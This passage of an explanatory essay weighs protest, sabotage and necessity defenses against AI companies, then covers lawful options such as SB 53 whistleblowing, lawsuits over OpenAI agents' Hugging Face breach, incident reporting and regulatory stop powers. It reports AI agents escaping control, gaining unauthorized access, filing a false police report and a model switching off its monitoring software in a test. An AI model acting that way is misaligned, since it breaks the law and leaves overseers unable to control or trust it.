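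The answer depends on whether the act is meant to physically stop the harm, delay it, or persuade other people to prevent it. Courts are most receptive to acts that physically stop a harm, but this is the effect that protesters outside AI companies are least likely to achieve.

### Copies, backups and rivals

The operator who shut down an agent at 2 a.m. prevented the harm, which was one attack on one night. The hospital would still have its records even if the company ran the same agent again the next day. But someone who fears superintelligence is worried about a system that any of several companies might build, so stopping one machine or even one company may barely reduce the danger.

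A trained model is essentially a very large file. Its developer normally keeps several copies and can run them on different machines, so losing some equipment interrupts the service without destroying the model. Developers also save their progress during training, and their staff would still know how to rebuild the model if every copy were lost.

Closing an office does even less to prevent the harm. Around the start of September 2026, security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike over pay. Anthropic told its employees that it was best to work from home, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect*. If employees can keep working from home, chaining the office door does little to stop them. Stop AI chained OpenAI's door on a Saturday in February 2025, when the offices were already closed. Sam Kirchner said at the time that the group would "try to prevent them from building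 that AGI system", KQED reported.

Rival developers are a bigger obstacle. The best models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best closed models available to the public. The true gap is probably longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But competitors with closed models may be closer behind those companies than any open model is.

These gaps limit what even a very successful act could achieve. If the nearest rival carries on as before, setting back the leading company delays the first feared system by no more than the length of the setback or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter. With a rival three months behind, even closing the leading company permanently would delay the system by at most three months. The rival might slow down if it had been copying the leader's methods, or speed up by hiring the leader's staff and taking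 its customers.

Replacement matters much less when the danger comes from a defect in one product. If a chatbot is recommending lethal doses to patients because of a fault, a competitor's chatbot probably doesn't have the same fault, so switching off the first protects patients even if they all move to the second.

### What a delay is worth

A delay can save people if someone uses it to prevent the harm. A passerby who keeps a man's head above water until the lifeboat arrives has helped to save him, even though the passerby could never have got him ashore. If the engineer's block holds for a day and a regulator uses that day to read the test results and stop the launch, the engineer has helped in the same way. But this depends on someone else stepping in, so an engineer who hasn't contacted anyone has only postponed the launch.

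Washington's law, which covers acts aimed at "minimizing" a harm, is more favorable to this argument than Minnesota's. Even in Washington, the defendant would have to explain what the extra time was for.

Whether delay alone does any good depends on whether the technology will kill people or save them. If extinction were certain, delaying it by a week would give eight billion people another week each, or about 150 million years of life in total. But if each year of delay leads to six million deaths, as the engineer who wanted faster progress assumed, a week's delay leads to about 115,000.

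### Does disruption win people over?

Stop AI's members point to the attention their blockades attracted, so their best claim is that they change opinion. The Ninth Circuit wouldn't accept this as causation under *Schoon*. That matters less morally, because persuading people is a respectable way to prevent harm, but the moral case still depends on whether disruption persuades them.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that disruptive protest backfires. It reports six online experiments on Americans, with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The participants read about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion, with tactics that included blocking highways and vandalizing property.

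More extreme tactics lowered support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also lowered support for its central cause, largely regardless of participants' own politics. Participants thought the extreme acts were immoral, felt less connected to the people who committed them, and so identified less with the movement.

James Ozden, who has studied the effects of climate protest, objects that the experimenters showed every participant a protest, whereas a real blockade gets far more coverage than a rally (summarized in *Feinberg et al., 2020*). Suppose a rally wins over 2% of the people who hear about it and a blockade wins over 1%. If 10,000 people hear about the rally and a million hear about the blockade, the rally gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. The objection is good as long as the blockade wins people over. If it instead puts off 1% of the million who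 hear about it, the movement loses 10,000 supporters.

There is some evidence that extreme protest can reduce support for a cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports an experiment with a control group in which extreme protests lowered support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops.

A group that makes itself unpopular could still help its more moderate allies by making them seem reasonable to the public. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. In two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that radical tactics produced this effect but a radical agenda did not.

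Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 in November 2022, in a campaign whose planners later went to prison. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

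A rise of 3.3 points in a few weeks is impressive for one campaign, but there was no comparison group of people who missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at about the same time. Someone who started following climate news that month would have heard more about both organizations. Ozden co-wrote the paper, and the Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protests, so both have some stake in the result.

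Two other studies found that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. In a survey experiment by Joly, participants disapproved of obstructive climate protests, but their support for the activists' goals didn't change significantly. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Reading about the blockade reduced support for the group in both samples. In the British sample, it also made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

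Nylund's team found that people were no more forgiving when the target was a fossil fuel company's headquarters than when it was a shopping center, though the team had expected them to be. This is discouraging for AI protesters, who might hope that people will judge them less harshly if they inconvenience only the company they blame.

| Study | The disruptive group | Moderate groups | The cause |
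| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support | — | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | — | More support | — |
| Ostarek and colleagues | — | Up 3.3 points | — |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Less support | No change | Less support for policies |
| Joly | Tactics unpopular | — | No significant change |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene | Less support | — | More concern in the British sample |

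A dash means the outcome wasn't among the main findings. The studies consistently show that disruption makes the disruptive group less popular, but their findings conflict on nearly everything else.

### Do these findings apply to AI?

Nylund thinks support for climate action may survive annoying protests because people already accept that the problem is urgent. Far fewer people have a settled view about human extinction from AI, so a blockade could do that cause more damage, but also more good, since some people would be hearing about the danger for the first time. Feinberg's team suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action, then become more moderate to keep the support it had gained. That advice fits Stop AI in 2024 fairly well. By late 2026 AI was constantly in the news, so another blockade could do much less to raise awareness.

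A radical flank can help moderates only if the public can tell the two apart. PauseAI US has tried hard to look different. Its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law, its organizers turn away signs with images such as blood, and at each protest a volunteer makes sure nobody is obstructing the sidewalk. Even so, WIRED mentioned Pause AI alongside Stop AI when it reported a threat linked to Stop AI, and PauseAI US had to issue a statement that the two groups were separate.

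The civil rights movement provides evidence about money and votes, which matter more than survey answers. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radicals helped moderates.

Omar Wasow's findings in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, are less favorable to radical tactics. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. To isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but is unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which was probably enough to decide that year's election.

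The violent protests Wasow studied were mostly riots, so we can't use his estimates to predict how voters would react to one engineer's sabotage. The nonviolent protests he studied don't closely resemble an AI blockade either. They were most effective when the police or white mobs attacked the marchers, because viewers could then see the injustice the marchers were describing. Viewers who see San Francisco police arrest and ticket someone in Anthropic's doorway learn nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

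All these researchers studied whole movements rather than the effect of one more participant. A person who joins a blockade probably adds very little to its effect, unless the protest is small enough that one more person gets it into the news.

### Lockdowns and monitoring

Protest can also make companies more defensive. On November 21, 2025, the day Kirchner missed a court hearing, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. An internal message said that someone from Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to WIRED. Someone in a police recording alleged that the suspect may have bought weapons. The company required employees to take off their badges when they left and advised them not to wear its logo. A senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

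Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner that week because he had assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to funds. It had told the police about its fears and taken steps to warn the companies' security teams. The group said it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he had a weapon. The group seems to have acted responsibly, but headlines still named it, and any company would now find it harder to treat its next sit-in as harmless.

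In September 2026, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was monitoring activists. An August job advertisement asked for an analyst to track global threats, and listed "activism" along with terrorism and crime. In a podcast, a security manager said the risk detection firm Samdesk had warned Anthropic an hour ahead that a protest would start early. Anthropic then took a visiting executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

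Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July, it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," and said the purpose was to notice early when someone's behavior was escalating. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company later reported to police.

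The headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) overstates this evidence. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) has an equally alarming headline, but the article says that nothing in the podcast shows that Anthropic has a system that can predict who will commit crimes, or that it investigated the protesters or reported them to police. Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary security work, and after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home that April, companies had good reason to take threats seriously.

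A more reasonable worry is that lawful protesters will suffer for other people's threats. Anthropic once told police that a user had written to Claude about buying a rifle and having the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". It didn't give the police the messages, citing company policy. Police didn't arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. The law professor Eric Goldman had some sympathy for the company, because it could be liable if it stayed silent and someone got hurt. But he thought that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who pose no danger. Anyone considering an illegal protest should take into account this harm to lawful protesters, which is far greater when the act is a violent threat.

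### A tiny chance of saving everyone

Someone who accepts all of this might still think the act is worth trying, because so much is at stake. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Suppose also that if the catastrophe is coming, disabling one company's system has a one-in-a-million chance of averting it. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

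8,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.000001 = 400

If the outage would kill two hospital patients on average, the act seems to do 200 times as much good as harm. Counting future people makes the result more extreme. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for a billion years. With that figure instead of eight billion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting the catastrophe is worth 500 expected lives.

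The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the chance that the act makes extinction more likely. A less careful rival might take the lead, or the public might stop listening to anyone who warns about AI. In the first calculation, the act lowers the overall chance of extinction by five in 100 million. If it also raises that chance by six in 100 million in these ways, the expected result is 80 more deaths, plus the two patients. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish five in 100 million from six, so the calculation doesn't show whether the act would help.

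The same reasoning can also justify almost anything. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that Kirchner had said almost any action he took was justifiable, because he believed OpenAI would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth." Most people who expect a catastrophe never threaten anyone, but a person who compares every act with eight billion deaths will find no ordinary harm large enough to rule an act out.

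Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal an enormous reward the next day if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

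Explaining why is surprisingly hard. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose you can save one person for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten. The gamble seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Each further step multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.99. After a thousand steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake, even though each one seems like an improvement.

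In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton answers that we should treat sufficiently small chances as zero. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but it needs a cutoff, and any cutoff looks arbitrary. Using it can also lead people to wrongly dismiss their chance of deciding an election. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an American voter had on average about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and it isn't foolish to vote partly because of that chance.

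The comparison with voting suggests that the size of the chance matters less than the evidence behind it. Gelman's team used polls and past elections to calculate the chance that one vote would be decisive, and voting for the better candidate makes that candidate more likely to win. A saboteur's estimate of one in a million is a guess, and the sabotage might make things worse. A person can sensibly act on a small chance that rests on evidence, especially if failure hurts nobody. This reasoning can defend some sit-ins, but not an act that would leave two patients dead if it failed.

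If judges let jurors multiply a tiny chance by eight billion lives, any defendant who feared extinction would win the comparison of harms, and a defendant who named a larger disaster would need even less evidence. Requiring a reasonable expectation of success prevents this. But it also excludes some acts that most people would want someone to attempt, such as an engineer cutting off one company's service for an hour for a 10% chance of stopping a system that is about to kill thousands of people. The Ninth Circuit's wording seems to leave that engineer without a defense. California's standard instruction has no separate requirement that the act be likely to work, so a jury there might be able to acquit.

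## Lawful ways to stop or report a dangerous system

To accept a necessity defense, a California jury must find that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, though it may not have to ask whether the act was likely to work. Courts disagree about what makes an alternative adequate. The Ninth Circuit held in *Schoon* that people can always petition Congress, while Washington's highest court held in George Taylor's case that an alternative must be effective. Someone alarmed about an AI system at the end of 2026 has more lawful options than Stop AI had when it first blocked OpenAI's doors in 2024, but most of them depend on an official or a judge who may decide to do nothing.

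### What employees can report under SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report AI dangers (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its rules apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

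The broadest protection is for "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The group might be a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security.

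This part of the law also requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An engineer who expects a faulty medical chatbot to kill one patient a week in different hospitals couldn't use this part of the law, however many patients died. LawAI points out that New York's whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person.

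SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or independent experts, so the law would not protect a researcher who shared information with an outside safety organization, as OpenAI's three fired researchers allegedly did.

The law's remedies protect employees better than its definitions do. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from speaking up. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is negligible for a company of this size, but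 an employee probably cares more about getting the job back.

In the earlier example, a manager hid from a regulator that a model had switched off its monitoring software during a test. If the test was designed to provoke that behavior, the result isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company needn't report it as one. But SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reasonably believed that the omission misled the state could report it.

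It is much less clear what would happen after a report. Companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which LawAI says has no clear power to make them change course. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer but has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits lawmakers with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. Both are useful, but an employee who fears a catastrophe also wants to reach someone who can stop it.

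### Contractors, outsiders and Europe

AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find faults, so contractors may be among the first to find a dangerous model. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law cover only employees. An AI company can also stop working with an outside evaluation firm whose findings it dislikes.

A federal statute that Congress passed in 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people, including contractors, immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't stop a company from ending someone's contract. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer's trade secret claim proceed against an employee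 who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it was too early to tell whether the immunity applied.

Anyone, including an outsider, can send a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission about a company that misleads its investors. This became more useful when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, because a listed company makes many more public statements that could be false. But the commission protects investors, so a company that describes its dangers honestly could carry on.

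SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let anyone report a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review reports from the public. A model that escapes control counts as an incident mainly when someone has died or been injured. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it might not have qualified unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

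European law gives contractors more protection. The EU whistleblower directive of 2019 covers the self-employed, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants as well as staff, provided they learned of a breach of EU law through their work. People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. One of the directive's examples of such a danger is a risk of irreversible damage, which fits the fear of losing control of AI much better than an ordinary imminence test does.

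In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for confidential and anonymous reports. Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to start in August 2026. These measures do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco, though the engineer could still send the office a tip.

Congress could close some of the American gaps by passing the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, and MeriTalk reported that a companion bill was planned in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had endorsed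 the bill and said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from speaking up.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no step after the bill's referral to the Senate's health and labor committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

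| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, reports of danger | Covered employees | Catastrophic risk | Very high threshold |
| California Labor Code | All employees | Violations of law | Excludes contractors |
| State incident reports | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Office needn't review reports from the public |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone who knows the secret | Suspected violations of law | Doesn't prevent dismissal |
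| Securities and Exchange Commission | Anyone | Misleading investors | Not concerned with safety itself |
| EU directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law | Little help to staff in California |

### Asking a judge to stop the work

People without inside information can go to court. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, suing OpenAI on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST's central argument is that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. LASST also accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

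Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the nonprofit LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents OpenAI from using the defense that the agents acted on their own. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

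Whether LASST can sue is a harder question, because the agents attacked somebody else. California lets a private group sue over unfair business practices only if it has lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that staff time can count as such a loss if the group diverted it to deal with a threat to its existing mission, but not if the time was spent preparing the lawsuit. To meet that test, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach.

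The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on November 12 make a similar argument. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). But they are asking for far more than LASST is, because they want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models.

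Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach and moves on to other incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, and in another, one filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

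- recursive self-improvement
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim is the most conventional, because hacking is already illegal. No statute forbids companies from building AI as capable as a person, so the nonprofits must persuade a judge that building it is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community. They cite the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. As in a necessity trial, a judge can't tell from such warnings when any harm will happen.

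By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Lawyers were already skeptical in September, when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examined whether anyone could sue before a disaster.

The attorney general of California can sue without showing a loss of his own. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026).

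Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

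This is the most promising of the three suits, because the state can issue subpoenas and has a clear right to sue. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If the company can resist the attorney general's subpoenas for months, a member of the public has little hope of finding out what happened.

Lawsuits may already have had some effect. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Pusateri then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI may have had its own reasons to pause after the breach, so the suit may not have caused it. But Stop AI had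 sought a temporary halt to training through its blockades, and nothing suggests that they produced one.

People who oppose slowing AI development can also go to court. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow it. The two engineers who secretly halt and restart the same system should settle their dispute in court too, since each side has to show its evidence and the loser can appeal.

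### Votes on data centers

Voters also stopped some projects directly. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

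The results make it hard for someone who fears those local harms to claim that politics is useless. A person who blocked a bulldozer in one of these towns in October would have to explain why the vote in November wasn't an adequate alternative. Local votes do much less to address the fear of extinction, because a company that can't build in one town can build in another, and residents of Harwood can't vote on what a laboratory in San Francisco trains. National politics may be more relevant. Swenson reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in the midterm elections and stress the need to regulate AI. But a new law could easily take longer than some protesters think we have.

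### Confidential reports on the aviation model

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report safety problems to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People trust NASA in large part because it has no power to punish anyone, and it has received more than two million reports.

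An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could collect near misses from staff, contractors and evaluators at every company. It might have spread the lessons of OpenAI's 80 losses of control while the incidents were still minor. Flying became much safer after the aviation system began in 1976, although better aircraft and training account for some of the improvement.

Hospitals have had less success with incident reporting. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had missed about 86% of the events that harmed patients in its sample, often because staff didn't think of the harm as something to report. AI companies could have the same problem if engineers come to regard escaped agents as routine.

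A more serious objection is that a confidential system may not satisfy the person who uses it. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymous annual summaries. This secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But an engineer who reports an alarming result and hears nothing for a year may conclude that nobody cares. SB 53 handles this problem reasonably well inside large companies by requiring them to send monthly updates to employees who report anonymously through the internal process. A public reporting office should also send monthly updates to the people who report to it.

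### Authority to stop unsafe work

Since 2013, US offshore drilling regulations have required operators to give everyone on a facility, including contractors, authority to stop work when they see an imminent danger. The person with ultimate authority on the facility decides when work may resume and must record the decision in writing.

Under a similar rule, an operator who halts an agent would be doing their job and would not need a necessity defense. The rule would also ease the unilateralist's curse, because someone else would decide when work resumes. Toyota's factories further limit the disruption from a mistaken halt. When a worker pulls the cord, a team leader comes, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem in time.

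The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster is a strong reason to doubt such policies. Workers already had the authority to stop a job when the rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 of them. A confidential survey of the crew weeks earlier had found that many feared reprisals for reporting problems. People are unlikely to use a formal right if they expect to lose their jobs for it, and an engineer who delays the launch of a major AI model could cost the company far more than a driller who pauses a job.

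American workers also have a legal right to refuse some dangerous work. In 1974, two men at a Whirlpool factory refused to step onto a wire screen twelve days after a colleague had fallen through one to his death. The Supreme Court upheld the rule protecting them in 1980. Much like a necessity test, the rule applies when workers reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help through the usual channels. However, it covers only danger to workers themselves. It would have to be extended considerably to protect an AI engineer who fears for other people and wants to stop a system, not just stop working on it.

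### An independent body that can halt a system

An engineer might be more willing to leave the decision about a dangerous system to someone who could order it stopped. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had happened, and nobody had to prove that one was imminent. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

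The same agency did much worse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner objected, and the agency let it run until mid-February. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay partly out of concern about the owner's costs, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting.

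AI companies are richer and more politically important than the owner of one power plant, so an AI regulator would face much greater pressure. It could also be too cautious and hold back useful systems for years. And while a company waited for permission to continue, a rival in another country could overtake it.

No American agency has a comparable power over AI training. The EU's AI Office can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this wouldn't necessarily stop the company from using the model internally. The Hugging Face agents came from internal use. Bot Mutiny notes that the office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks, and that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. An agency with power over internal testing would be the most valuable reform for people who fear a catastrophe. It would need its own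 experts and a budget that didn't depend on the companies, or it could easily repeat the mistake at Davis-Besse.

### Sentences that recognize conscience

Courts could also punish conscientious offenders less severely without accepting that the law was wrong. English judges already do this, including for the Just Stop Oil members who planned to disrupt the M25. The US federal sentencing guidelines long allowed a lower sentence for someone who broke the law to avoid a perceived greater harm, but only if the circumstances significantly reduced society's interest in punishing the act. The guidelines gave mercy killing as an example and excluded people who passed defense secrets to a hostile power because they thought government policy was mistaken.

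Lighter sentences for milder acts can steer people toward those acts, although they don't give anyone a way to stop a dangerous system. If a sit-in leads to a fine and sabotage to several years in prison, a frightened person has a strong reason to choose the sit-in. That reason is weaker if both lead to prison.

Leniency weakens deterrence, and a judge can't easily measure conscience. A judge who admires a cause may find its supporters more sincere than their opponents. It would be safer to base most of any sentence reduction on what the person did. Someone who acted openly, hurt nobody, did nothing irreversible and had already tried the available channels would deserve a lighter sentence whatever their views on AI. Wynd Kaufmyn's 14 days in jail looks rather harsh by that standard, though chaining a door shut can be dangerous if people are inside.

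### How reporting channels affect a necessity defense

A new reporting channel lets the prosecutor ask why the defendant didn't use it. Wayne Hsiung lost partly because he had never sworn the complaint that would have obliged a magistrate to order a search of the farm. SB 53 gives members of the public no comparable power, because the state doesn't have to read their reports. A protester who ignored the reporting system would still look careless, but one who used it and got no answer could fairly argue that it wasn't an adequate alternative.

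If a competent agency examines the evidence and finds the system safe, the channel has worked, even if the protester dislikes the answer. Anyone who then breaks in to disable the system is overruling the agency. With the nonprofits' lawsuit, too, it matters whether the court considers the danger. If a judge dismisses the case because the plaintiffs suffered no loss of their own, defendants can point out that the courts never considered the danger. But if a judge hears the experts and finds the danger too speculative, a jury will probably hear about the same weaknesses in the evidence.

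A channel can also fail because the company has too much influence over it. An AI defendant could borrow Kenneth Ward's argument about the fossil fuel industry's political influence, but the argument would be far more convincing with specific evidence, such as a draft shutdown order that officials withdrew after the company complained about the cost.

A fast official response matters most when an engineer learns at 9 p.m. that a dangerous model will go online at 9 a.m. If the state had an expert on duty all night who could order a delay, an engineer who blocked the launch without calling would have almost no defense. The defense would be much stronger if the engineer had called and been promised only a reply on Monday.
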